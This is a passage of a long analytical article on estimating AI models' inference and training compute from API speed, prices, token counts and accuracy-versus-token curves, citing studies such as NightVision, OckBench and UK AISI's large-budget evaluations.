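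One provider may also sell the same model at several prices. Keenable's *The newest closed models charge anywhere from 12 cents to $150* (2026) reports that OpenRouter listed Claude Opus 4.7's fast mode at $150 per million output tokens in late August. The ordinary price of the next version, Opus 4.8, was $25 in July, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026). Anthropic also sells batch processing, where customers wait longer for results, at half the ordinary price. A Claude Opus token can therefore be about twelve times as expensive in fast mode as in batch processing. If the two versions are similar in size, hardly any of that difference reflects FLOP per token.

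Prices can also change. Google charges the same for two of its newest models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, and plans to double both prices on 1 December, according to the software developer Simon Willison. An outsider who estimated compute from price would get an answer twice as high in December as in November.

Providers also differ in how they charge for long contexts, where attention takes more work per token. Epoch AI notes that the cached-input price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models doubles for long contexts, while Claude's price per token stays the same. Comparing short requests avoids this difference, and Erdil did so for GPT-4o's speed.

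### Estimating size from the wait for the first token

Because the time to first token depends more on arithmetic, it might be a better guide to a model's size than generation speed. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, tested this idea with a method they call NightVision. For very long inputs, attention dominates the reading time, which they model as

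T ≈ β × L × d × ℓ² + α

where ℓ is now the length of the input, L and d are the number of layers and the hidden dimension as before, and α and β are constants that they fit to models of known design. The length is squared because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. Timing inputs of different lengths gives the product L × d, so an outsider who knows d can solve for L.

NightVision estimates d from the probabilities that some APIs report alongside each generated token. A model calculates the scores of all its possible next tokens from d numbers, so the scores can vary in only about d independent ways. NightVision estimates the number of ways by collecting probabilities for the same tokens after thousands of different prompts. It then calculates a parameter count from L and d, on the assumption that the model has a design similar to Llama's.

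Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. Its estimates of d were off by 23% on average. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, its parameter counts were off by about 53% on average with an accurate value of d, and about 65% with the estimated value. For smaller models, the error was often more than 100%, because attention did not dominate the reading time.

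A 53% error would be quite good for a closed commercial model, but Ellis and colleagues took their timings under much easier conditions. They ran each model themselves on a single H100, sent one request at a time and asked for one token of output. They repeated each measurement 100 times, subtracted the time for a one-token input, and switched off reasoning in the Qwen models that allowed it. Timings on H200 and A100 chips gave similar errors, so changing the chip does not necessarily make the method less accurate. But a commercial service also has queues, caches and batches of other customers' requests, and Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the method in varied serving environments.

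The method is also expensive. Estimating d took a median of about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million. Measuring the timing takes only about 10 million tokens, or $10, but timing alone does not give the parameter count. A provider could prevent the estimate of d by not reporting probabilities. For mixture-of-experts models, even a successful estimate would reveal little about how many expert parameters each token uses, because the timing formula describes attention.

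### Estimates for models of 2026

Another method estimates the parameter counts of more recent closed models without using speed or price. It tests how many obscure facts a model has memorised, on the theory that storing more facts takes more parameters. Bojie Li of the startup Pine AI published the test in April 2026, after calibrating it on 89 open models. The essay *Or, did a chief scientist of an AI assistant startup conclusively show* lists some of his estimates, including 5.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 9.7 trillion for GPT-5.5 and 720 billion for GPT-4o.

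Li's figure for GPT-4o is 3.6 times Erdil's, but both estimates are rough. The AI analyst Alan D. Thompson gives the 90% interval of Li's method for GPT-5.5 as 3.2 to 28.7 trillion, or about a factor of three either way. If the margin for GPT-4o is similar, Li's estimate could be as low as about 240 billion, while Erdil's could be as high as 400 billion, so the two are compatible.

These are again total parameters. Among the mixture-of-experts models that Ellis and colleagues tested, the active share ranged from 11% in Qwen3-30B-A3B to 32% in a small IBM Granite model. If GPT-5.5 fell in that range, the interval for its active parameters would run from about 360 billion to 9 trillion. The largest models may well activate a smaller share, which would extend the interval downwards. A total parameter count with a threefold error therefore gives a much less precise estimate of compute per token.

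### Open models on many hosts

Open models allow a direct test of how well speed and price indicate compute per token. Their sizes are public and many companies host them, so differences in speed and price between hosts of the same model cannot come from its size. Li and colleagues collected prices and timings from such hosts in the last quarter of 2025 through AI Ping, a service that chooses between hosts for its customers. It listed 29 hosts, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3.1.

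For popular models, most hosts charged within 5% of the developer's own price. Li and colleagues think hosts may set their prices by the official one, in which case twenty similar prices are little better than one as evidence of what a model costs to run. Some prices differed by more. About 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B would have cost customers 7,355 yuan at the official price, but AI Ping cut that by 37.8%, to 4,577 yuan, by choosing between hosts. If size were inferred in proportion to price, the lower figure would suggest that this 32-billion-parameter model had 20 billion parameters.

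Speeds varied much more. Over about a million requests to DeepSeek-V3.2, choosing between hosts raised the average generation speed by about 90% compared with DeepSeek's own service. An outsider who assumed speed was inversely proportional to size would conclude the faster service ran a model about half as large. The spread between the slowest and fastest hosts was probably wider, since this comparison covers only the official service and the hosts AI Ping selected. Several models also became faster in the weeks after their release, so a measurement from launch week can be misleading later.

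Li and colleagues disclose that they work for the company behind AI Ping, which gives them an interest in showing that the choice of host matters. They also could not confirm that every host ran the same weights, and some hosts may have stored them with fewer bytes per parameter to gain speed. That possibility hardly weakens the result here, because the provider of a closed model can do the same without telling anyone.

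The fairest comparison would use a host that sells both a closed model and an open one of known size, as some large cloud companies do. Using one host removes some of the differences between companies, but the host may still use different chips, batch sizes or draft models for the two. If the open model has 50 billion active parameters and runs at 100 tokens a second, a closed model that runs at 50 tokens a second might have about 100 billion. Given the spread for DeepSeek-V3.2, it seems reasonable to assume an error of at least a factor of two, even for a careful estimate.

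### From compute per token to training compute

Suppose an outsider somehow knew the compute per token exactly. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass, so

training compute ≈ 3 × forward FLOP per token × training tokens.

For an ordinary model, this is the same as 6ND. It also works for a looped model if the model loops as many times in training as in use. Marchenko and colleagues trained their model with four loops, but it could stop after three when generating text, so an estimate based on its speed at three loops would understate its training compute by about a quarter.

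The number of training tokens is still missing. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, it makes this much difference:

| Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | 20 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 10 trillion | 100 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 16.7 trillion | 167 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 40 trillion | 400 | 2.4 × 10^25 |

The range covers a factor of twenty and includes the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the number of active parameters is also uncertain by a factor of two either way, the range grows to a factor of eighty, from 6 × 10^23 to 4.8 × 10^25.

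Developers have reasons to choose very different points in this range. According to the 2022 Chinchilla scaling law, training on roughly 20 tokens per parameter gets the most capability out of a fixed amount of training compute. But a developer that expects many customers can save money by training a smaller model for longer, because each answer then costs less. Erdil points to Meta's Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, which are the same size, although Meta used much more compute to train Llama 3 70B.

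Small models of similar size can differ widely in training compute. Marchenko and colleagues trained their 1.4-billion-parameter looped model on 310 billion tokens, while Ouro-1.4B, which has the same architecture, was trained on 7.7 trillion. The smaller run used about 3% as much compute as the larger one. Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model of similar size, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

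On the same hardware and with the same number of loops, the two 1.4-billion-parameter looped models would generate tokens at the same speed and cost the same to run. A customer could not tell from speed and cost, even if measured perfectly, that one model had taken about thirty times as much compute to train. The difference does show in the quality of the answers, as Ouro-1.4B scores higher on most benchmarks.

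## Price per task

The price per task is the total a customer pays for one answered question or completed job. It depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens used, so a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it needs many tokens. Providers and customers care more about the price per task than the price per token, which is why several groups have tracked how it changes over time.

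### From tokens to dollars

The price of a task is

T_in × P_in + T_cache × P_cache + T_out × P_out

where T_in, T_cache and T_out are the numbers of new input, cached input and output tokens, and each P is the price of one such token. Reasoning tokens count as output. Some providers also charge extra for storing input in the cache. The Decoder lists these prices for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5:

| Type of token | Price per million |
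|---|---|
| Input | $5.00 |
| Input stored in the cache for five minutes | $6.25 |
| Input read from the cache | $0.50 |
| Output | $25.00 |

At these prices, a request with 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, like the one in OpenAI's example record, would cost about 3 cents. Its 1,024 reasoning tokens would account for 85% of that cost. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) calls this percentage the reasoning cost share.

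The price per task can change while list prices stay the same. Anthropic charged the same rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40% more per task. If the proportions of input, cached input and output did not change, Opus 4.7 used 30 to 40% more tokens. The extra tokens could come from longer reasoning, or only from a tokenizer that splits text into smaller pieces.

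The same arithmetic works when both prices fall. Suppose a new model's list prices are 20% lower than the last model's, and the same work costs 40% less. The new model then uses 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75 times as many tokens, or 25% fewer. This again assumes the same mix of tokens. An Opus 5 output token costs fifty times as much as a cached input token, so a customer could also save a lot by making better use of the cache, even if the model writes just as much.

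### Repeated input in long tasks

An agent, a model that works through a long task with tools, resends the whole conversation with each request. If the first request has B input tokens and each round adds another a, then n requests contain a total of

n × B + a × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

input tokens. Doubling the number of requests doubles the output but can nearly quadruple the input.

Take a hypothetical task with 50 requests that starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions. Each round adds 2,000 tokens, of which the model writes 400 and its tools return 1,600. At Opus 5 prices, the bill would be:

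| | Tokens | Cost without a cache | Cost with a cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 108,000 | $0.54 | $0.68 |
| Repeated input | 2,842,000 | $14.21 | $1.42 |
| Output | 20,000 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Total | 2,970,000 | $15.25 | $2.60 |

Repeated input is the largest cost in both cases. Caching lowers the bill by 83%, although the model does the same task and writes the same text.

The harness, the software around a model in a test, has a large effect on the price. One harness might delete old search results from the conversation, while another might wait so long between requests that the cache expires. Two evaluators could therefore correctly report very different prices for the same model and benchmark.

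The cache also changes how much computation a dollar represents. With 50 billion active parameters, and ignoring attention, the run would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP without a cache and about 1.3 × 10^16 with one. The cache cuts compute by a factor of 23 but the price by only a factor of six, so converting both bills to FLOP at the same rate would give a badly wrong estimate for at least one run.

### What a benchmark run costs

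Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs each one through a fixed collection of benchmarks called the Intelligence Index. It publishes average counts of input, reasoning and answer tokens, along with prices. Multiplying the counts by the prices gives the cost of the run, and dividing by the number of questions gives the price per task. The article *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports the totals for three models from late 2025:

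| Model | Output tokens | Cost of the run | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48 million | $1,498 | $31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 92 million | $1,201 | $13 |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 81 million | $859 | $11 |

The last column divides the total cost, including input, by the number of output tokens. Opus 4.5 wrote the fewest tokens and cost the most. Its higher cost per token could reflect a larger model or a higher profit margin. Newer models have replaced all three, so the costs are out of date, but ranking models by tokens still differs from ranking them by price.

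Averages can hide a few very long answers. Wani and colleagues found that the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20 generated 870,000 output tokens on an instruction-following test, while the reasoning version generated 48,000. They suspected a fault, such as the model repeating itself endlessly, and left the pair out of their averages. A price per task calculated from that run would have been a poor guide to the model's normal use.

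A price per attempt also does not account for wrong answers. If each question costs 30 cents and the model answers 75% of questions correctly, each correct answer costs 40 cents. Most studies of price trends avoid this problem by comparing models at the same score.

### How fast the price is falling

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached the same score with about 5 million.

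The number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6, but the cost fell by a factor of only about three because each token had become nearly three times as expensive. If prices were proportional to compute per token, GPT-5.2 would have used about a third as much inference compute as o4-mini, rather than the roughly one ninth implied by token counts alone. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about a fivefold fall over a year. Epoch AI puts the general trend "very roughly" at five to ten times a year.

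Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, reached the same range with many more models. They took the token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark runs and multiplied them by the lowest prices on archived Artificial Analysis pages, starting in April 2024. For each benchmark, they then fitted

log(price of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

where logit(score) is the logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score. It undoes the S-shaped curve that scores tend to follow. The coefficient β₂ gives the rate at which the price changes when the score stays the same.

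Gundlach and colleagues' main results use only models on the "Pareto frontier", which excludes any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. On graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, the price of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. When they included all models, the fall was smaller by almost a factor of two. For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, they had only 19 models, and the uncertainty range included no fall.

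In *The plunging price of thought*, a more recent study for Epoch AI that also covers different effort settings, Emberson and Roodman (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. They found that the cost had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of about thirteen a year. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, quotes their figures for a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.0004.

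Some estimates are much higher. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated how quickly the cost of running the Intelligence Index had fallen. He did the work for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For each of several minimum scores, he tracked the cheapest model that met it and fitted a line to its cost over time. In the median fit, the cost fell by a factor of 73 per year.

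*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) studied the whole market and found a much slower fall. It combined 21,024 list prices with a capability score for each model, estimated from 64 benchmarks, to track the monthly price of the same capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token for the same capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%). The prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year. Nearly all the improvement came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price.

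Zhu also tried to calculate a trend in price per task, but the data were not good enough. One version of the calculation gives a rise of 36% a year, another a rise of 120% and a third a fall of 38%. The 95% interval for each includes zero change. Artificial Analysis had measured the token counts only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply the same counts to earlier months. He has withdrawn the per-task result that appeared in the first version of his paper.

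### Why the estimates disagree

| Study | What it prices | How many times cheaper per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier study | One token, from the cheapest model that reaches a given score | 9 to 900 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run, Pareto-frontier models | 5 to 10 |
| Emberson and Roodman | A question, at the cheapest model and setting | 13 |
| Ruiloba Portilla | An Intelligence Index run, from the cheapest model that reaches a given score | 73 (median) |
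| Zhu | One token, all models with benchmark scores | 1.7 |
| Zhu | A task, all models with the necessary data | Not established |

Epoch AI's earlier study used the price per million tokens, which does not reflect changes in how many tokens a model needs. A reasoning model can have a low price per token and still produce a large bill because it uses many tokens. The per-task studies include the extra tokens, and Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason for their lower estimate.

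Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from which scores each study tracks. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of matching a new record score falls by about 66% a quarter at first, but by only 32% a quarter after two years. Sustained for a year, those rates would cut the cost 75-fold and fivefold. A study of recent records could therefore get a result close to Ruiloba Portilla's median, while a study of older scores could get one near the bottom of Gundlach and colleagues' range. Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, where prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

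The way a study combines its results can matter even more. Ruiloba Portilla also calculated an average that gave more weight to the lines with the smallest statistical error, and got 32,000 times a year. He traced this to the line for models scoring at least 20 on the index, where the very high cost of OpenAI's o1 made the fall look extremely steep. Without that line, the weighted average was 27 times a year. When a line is fitted to only a few points, its statistical error can be small because the points happen to lie close to it, so this weighting is risky. The median is more sensible, but the trend has not been measured precisely if one line can change the weighted average this much.

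Zhu's estimate is lower partly because it includes expensive models even when a cheaper one is just as capable. That can't explain the whole gap, because when Zhu tracked only the lowest token price among models above a fairly high level of capability, it fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year, far below thirteen. That figure covers only January 2025 to July 2026 and leaves out changes in the number of tokens per task. His per-task prices include token counts, but they cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so he does not claim to have tested their result.

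These trends make it hard to use price to check training compute when models have different release dates. If prices fall thirteenfold a year, a model released six months after another would reach the same score for 3.6 times less money, even if training compute explained none of the difference. The factor would be 2.2 if prices fell fivefold a year and 8.5 if they fell 73-fold. An outsider would get a better comparison from models released within a few weeks of each other than from correcting for release date with any of these rates.

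### More spending or larger tasks

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark on new models stayed flat or rose even as the price of a given score fell. They attribute this to demand for better results, which require larger models and longer reasoning. The questions in GPQA Diamond do not change, so a higher cost per question reflects higher spending on the same task. In tests of long agent tasks, a higher average cost may only mean that newer models are completing larger jobs.

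In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, separates these two causes by looking at an AI's cost as a share of what a person would cost. He uses "inference scaling" only for gains that come from raising this share.

If a person costs $100 an hour, an AI that completes a one-hour task for $3 and an eight-hour task for $24 costs 3% as much as the person on both. If a new model needed $24 for the one-hour task, it would cost 24% as much as the person, and any improvement in its results might come from the extra spending.

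Greenblatt expects a model's costs to stay roughly proportional to task length up to some point, after which extra computation helps less. For work that is easy to check, he suggests that a model past that point might need eight times the compute to complete tasks twice as long. Its cost relative to a human's would then quadruple. His charts use invented data to show what he expects.

A separate analysis by Redwood Research finds that, on tasks of the length that a model completes half the time, current leading models cost roughly 3% as much as a person. It also finds that this share has not increased as models have become more capable. If so, larger bills for agent tasks are poor evidence that inference spending explains the better results. The improvement could come from more training compute, but it could also come from better data or algorithms.

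However, a constant share of human cost does not necessarily mean constant computation. Each generation of chips does more arithmetic per dollar, so a model that still costs $3 for an hour's work may use more FLOP than its predecessor. Ruling out extra inference compute would also require knowing how much computation the $3 bought.

### From price to compute

Price sets an upper limit on compute per task as well as per token, and the limit per task does not depend on the provider's token count. With an H200 at $3 an hour and full speed, as before, one dollar buys about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP. A question that costs $0.30 can therefore use at most about 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP, and one that costs $0.0004 at most about 4.7 × 10^14.

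This limit holds for any tokenizer and any number of reasoning chains. It also covers looped models, whose extra passes do not appear in a usage record. A provider that inflated its token counts would raise the price and so loosen the limit, but could not make the model appear to use less compute than it did.

The limit is also very loose. If GPT-5.6 Luna processed 1,000 tokens in total for each $0.0004 question, it could have up to about 240 billion active parameters with chips running at full speed, or 12 billion at 5% of full speed. In either case, the model could be larger if it ran on newer chips that do more arithmetic per dollar or if it were sold below cost. Zhu notes that subsidies and strategy may keep prices in this market far from cost.

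Outsiders can estimate what an open model costs to run, excluding the provider's profit. Wani and colleagues estimated that owning and running a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips costs about $23 an hour over five years, assuming enough work to keep it busy. They measured how many tokens per second the server generated with each model and used that to calculate a cost per token. Customers of a closed model can't do this because they can't run the model themselves.

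Changes in price are no easier to convert into changes in compute. Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the part of the price decline that came from needing less computation. They used only open models, where competition should keep profits low, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a fall of about threefold per year. According to Hindustan Times, Emberson and Roodman also suggest that providers can charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. Treating the whole fall in price as a fall in inference compute would therefore overstate how much compute fell.

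Training compute is one step further away. The cost of training does not depend on how many questions customers ask, so a provider can recover it through a small charge on many tasks or a large charge on few. Even a perfect measurement of inference compute per task would leave very different possibilities for training, as these two hypothetical models show:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 100 billion | 10 billion |
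| Tokens per task | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Inference compute per task (FLOP) | 4 × 10^14 | 4 × 10^14 |
| Training tokens | 20 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |

Suppose Model B makes up for its smaller size by reasoning longer, so that both reach the same score. If their providers also charge the same per FLOP, the two models cost the same per task. Yet Model A took ten times as much compute to train and is above the EU's threshold, while Model B is well below it. A customer could tell them apart only by how many tokens each needed to reach that score.

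## Accuracy measured against tokens spent

An accuracy-token curve plots a model's benchmark score against the number of tokens it uses. The curves of Models A and B in the last example would lie far apart, even though the two models cost the same per task. A score published with one token count gives a single point on the curve. Evaluators can find other points by changing the effort setting, cutting reasoning traces short, or sampling several answers to each question.

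### Changing the effort setting

The easiest method is to run the whole benchmark at each effort setting, average the output tokens in the usage records, and plot the averages against the scores. It works on closed models because nobody has to read the reasoning. Du, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *OckBench*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 this way on 200 mathematics problems:

| Effort | Average output tokens | Accuracy |
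|---|---|---|
| Low | 5,003 | 41.5% |
| Medium | 15,683 | 63.0% |
| High | 19,541 | 66.0% |

Medium effort used about three times as many tokens as low effort and scored 21.5 points higher. High effort added only 3 points, which could be chance with 200 problems.

The evaluator cannot choose where the points fall, and here none fall between 5,000 and 15,700 tokens. Settings with the same name also use different numbers of tokens in different models. GPT-5-mini averaged 29,297 tokens at high effort, about 50% more than GPT-5.2, so running both at "high" does not compare them at equal token budgets.

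### Cutting a trace short

An evaluator who has the full reasoning text can choose the token budgets exactly. *LLM Complexity* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) had five open models solve problems such as sorting a list. For each problem, the model wrote one trace of 16,000 tokens, with prompts to continue if it stopped early. The study cut the trace at fixed lengths, starting at 1,000 tokens, and asked the model to answer from each partial trace. The share of correct answers at each length gives the curve.

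All the points come from the same reasoning, so a higher score at 8,000 tokens than at 4,000 can't be due to a luckier attempt. The method requires a visible reasoning trace, so Wu and colleagues used only open models.

Running a closed model once with a generous output limit and recording how many tokens each answer took gives an estimate of its accuracy at smaller budgets. The score at 4,000 tokens, for example, is the share of questions the model answered correctly within 4,000 tokens. This works better than setting a low limit, which the reasoning can use up before any answer appears. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this method on closed models. The method may understate what a model can do with few tokens, because a model told it had only 4,000 might have answered sooner.

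### Sampling several answers

An evaluator can also ask the same question several times and add up the tokens. This works on closed models too. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k answers is correct. If each independent attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model had a 20% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, its pass@10 on that question would be 89%. A benchmark average of 20% would usually rise less than that over ten attempts, because the model almost never gets some of the questions right.

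Pass@k assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer among the ten. That is realistic for a program with automatic tests, but much less so for medical advice. Taking the most common answer avoids this problem, but it fails when the model usually gives the same wrong answer.

### Tokens used and tokens allowed

The evaluator sets a token budget before the run, but the model determines how much it uses. In experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, models could use up to 10 million tokens on each FrontierMath problem. Without feedback on their answers, they used up the budget in only 6% of runs. The other 94% ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. Two models with equal budgets can therefore use very different numbers of tokens.

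Models also differ in how their token use varies across questions. Du and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 used more tokens as the problems got harder. Google's Gemini 3 Pro used about 20,000 tokens on nearly every problem, except the hardest few, where it reached its output limit. The two models had almost the same average, but that average is a much better estimate of the length of a typical answer for Gemini than for GPT-5.2.

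Comparing long answers with short ones from the same run can wrongly suggest that longer reasoning makes a model less accurate. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, found that 97% of the models they tested used more compute on wrong answers than on right ones. Hard questions probably cause both the long traces and the wrong answers. To measure what extra tokens contribute, the evaluator has to vary the token budget while keeping the questions the same.

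### The shape of the curve

Over the middle of its range, the curve is roughly a straight line when the token axis is logarithmic:

score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(T)

where T is the number of tokens, b is the number of points gained from a tenfold increase, and a sets the height of the line. Between low and medium effort, GPT-5.2 gained about 43 points per tenfold increase, or 13 points per doubling. Each further gain of 13 points would require another doubling, so costs rise exponentially while scores rise steadily.

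The line cannot continue forever, because no score can exceed 100%. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) describes the full curve as S-shaped and nearly straight between about 20% and 80%. The article also reproduces results from *Large Language Monkeys*, an experiment that ran models up to thousands of times and kept the best answer. Those curves look much like the one OpenAI published for o1, so a straight line is not evidence of sophisticated reasoning.

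Many curves flatten well below 100%, and where this happens depends on the questions. Prucs and colleagues ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b at three effort settings:

| Effort | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | MATH500 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | AIME 2025 (harder competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 92.2% | 89.6% | 55.0% | 43.3% |
| Medium | 93.4% | 95.6% | 68.6% | 56.6% |
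| High | 92.9% | 95.4% | 70.7% | 80.0% |

Extra reasoning barely changed accuracy on school arithmetic. On MATH500 it stopped helping after medium effort, but on AIME the score was still rising at the highest setting. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each one is worth 3.3 points, but the 37-point rise is too large to be explained by chance.

The main experiment covered 19 open models, each answering every question once with no token limit other than its context length. Prucs and colleagues calculated the FLOP per question, including attention, and looked for the Pareto frontier, this time of accuracy against compute. The frontier flattened below 10^16 FLOP per question on GSM8K and MATH500, and at much higher compute on AIME and GPQA Diamond. The 10^16 figure is a loose bound, since Llama 3.1-8B would have to write about 170,000 tokens to use that much.

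Most models contribute only one point, so the frontier connects points from different models. It shows the best score at each level of compute, but not how much any one model gains by reasoning for longer. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 76.7% on AIME and Google's much larger Gemma 3 27B scored 26.7%, a gap that reflects their training as well as how long they reasoned.

Measured accuracy also depends on the test conditions. OpenAI reports 91.7% on AIME for gpt-oss-20b at high effort, while Prucs and colleagues measured 80.0%. They used the same prompts and scoring for every model, so their results are easier to compare with each other than with the developers' own.

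### Budgets of millions of tokens

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at UK AISI, studied how much evaluations miss by stopping too early. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with far larger budgets than usual. They also used earlier UK AISI results for an overlapping set of models on two cybersecurity benchmarks.

The models could submit up to 999 answers per run. When a conversation grew too long, the harness replaced the earlier part with a summary so that the model could continue. In half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, the model was told after each submission whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, was given a partial score. In the other half, it was told only that its answer had been saved. Each model attempted each task five times under each condition.

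| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Tested limit | Gain with feedback (points) | Gain without (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.9 | 11.4 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 15.5 | 8.3 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.2 | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
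| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last column shows the average gain over both conditions per tenfold increase in budget. TerminalBench's gain was small mainly because its budget rose by only 37%. By this measure, it gained nearly as much as FrontierMath.

McFadyen and colleagues considered a score to have levelled off if it rose by less than about 0.3 points over the last doubling of the token budget, equivalent to a slope below 1 point per tenfold increase. By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, as were all ten models tested on a set of short hacking exercises at 50 million. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off before 16,000 tokens.

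On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier, and most of the newer ones continued to improve. This result is fragile because the test used only 12 problems. With 60 runs per model and condition, a single success during the last doubling of tokens adds 1.7 points, enough to make a flat curve look like it is still rising. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six models levelled off between 64,000 and 5 million tokens.

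The two cybersecurity benchmarks also show that a plateau can have different causes. In a simulated attack on a company network with a limit of 100 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, whereas Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack.

Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam. Further submissions raised the score by 25.2 points over the first answer when the model was told whether it was right, and by 9.3 points when it was not. A model told that its answer is wrong can rule it out and try another. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions, where a model could have simply guessed until it was correct.

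Even without feedback, a run counted as a success if any submitted answer was right, including one that the model later replaced with a wrong answer. The published curves can therefore never fall as token use increases. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks, so a customer who receives one answer should expect lower accuracy than the curves show.

A plateau may also come from the method rather than the model. On HealthBench, longer runs added almost nothing, but when McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget among ten attempts, the share of cases with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%. On Humanity's Last Exam, it rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, it rose by only 3 points, and ten attempts did better than one only when the total budget was at least 9 million tokens. Difficult mathematics seems to need one long attempt more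 than many short ones.

All these budgets count both input and output tokens. In the earlier example of a 50-request task, output made up less than 1% of the 2.97 million tokens. A budget of 10 million total tokens is therefore not comparable with 10 million reasoning tokens. Converting it to FLOP would require knowing how much of the input came from the cache.

### Differences between models

A better model's curve can lie further left, rise more steeply or level off at a higher score. These improvements are easy to confuse when each model has only one published point. Du and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, scored 43.5% with an average of 25,492 tokens. GPT-5.2 at low effort scored 41.5% with 5,003 tokens, about a fifth as many. At high effort, GPT-5.2 still used fewer tokens than DeepSeek and scored 22.5 points higher, so its curve is probably higher as well as further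 left.

The fivefold gap is probably larger than it would be on an ordinary benchmark, because Du and colleagues selected the 200 problems from an existing pool on which models' token counts differed most. They also counted tokens with each model's own tokenizer, so some of the gap may come from differences in how the tokenizers split text.

Du and colleagues also report that larger models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family were more accurate and used fewer tokens than smaller ones. Of two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the one with 7 billion parameters averaged 41,415 tokens, while the one with 14 billion averaged 13,211 and scored higher. Smaller models may use more tokens partly because they fail more often and wrong answers tend to be longer.

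The pattern has exceptions even within *OckBench*. The 235-billion-parameter thinking model scored higher than Qwen3-4B-Thinking (38.5% against 22.0%) but used slightly more tokens on average (28,558 against 27,238).

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks in this part of their analysis. For the tasks they could solve, newer models used fewer output tokens on four of the benchmarks, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. A test with a small token budget could miss much of the improvement, which makes it harder to infer training compute from the curves.

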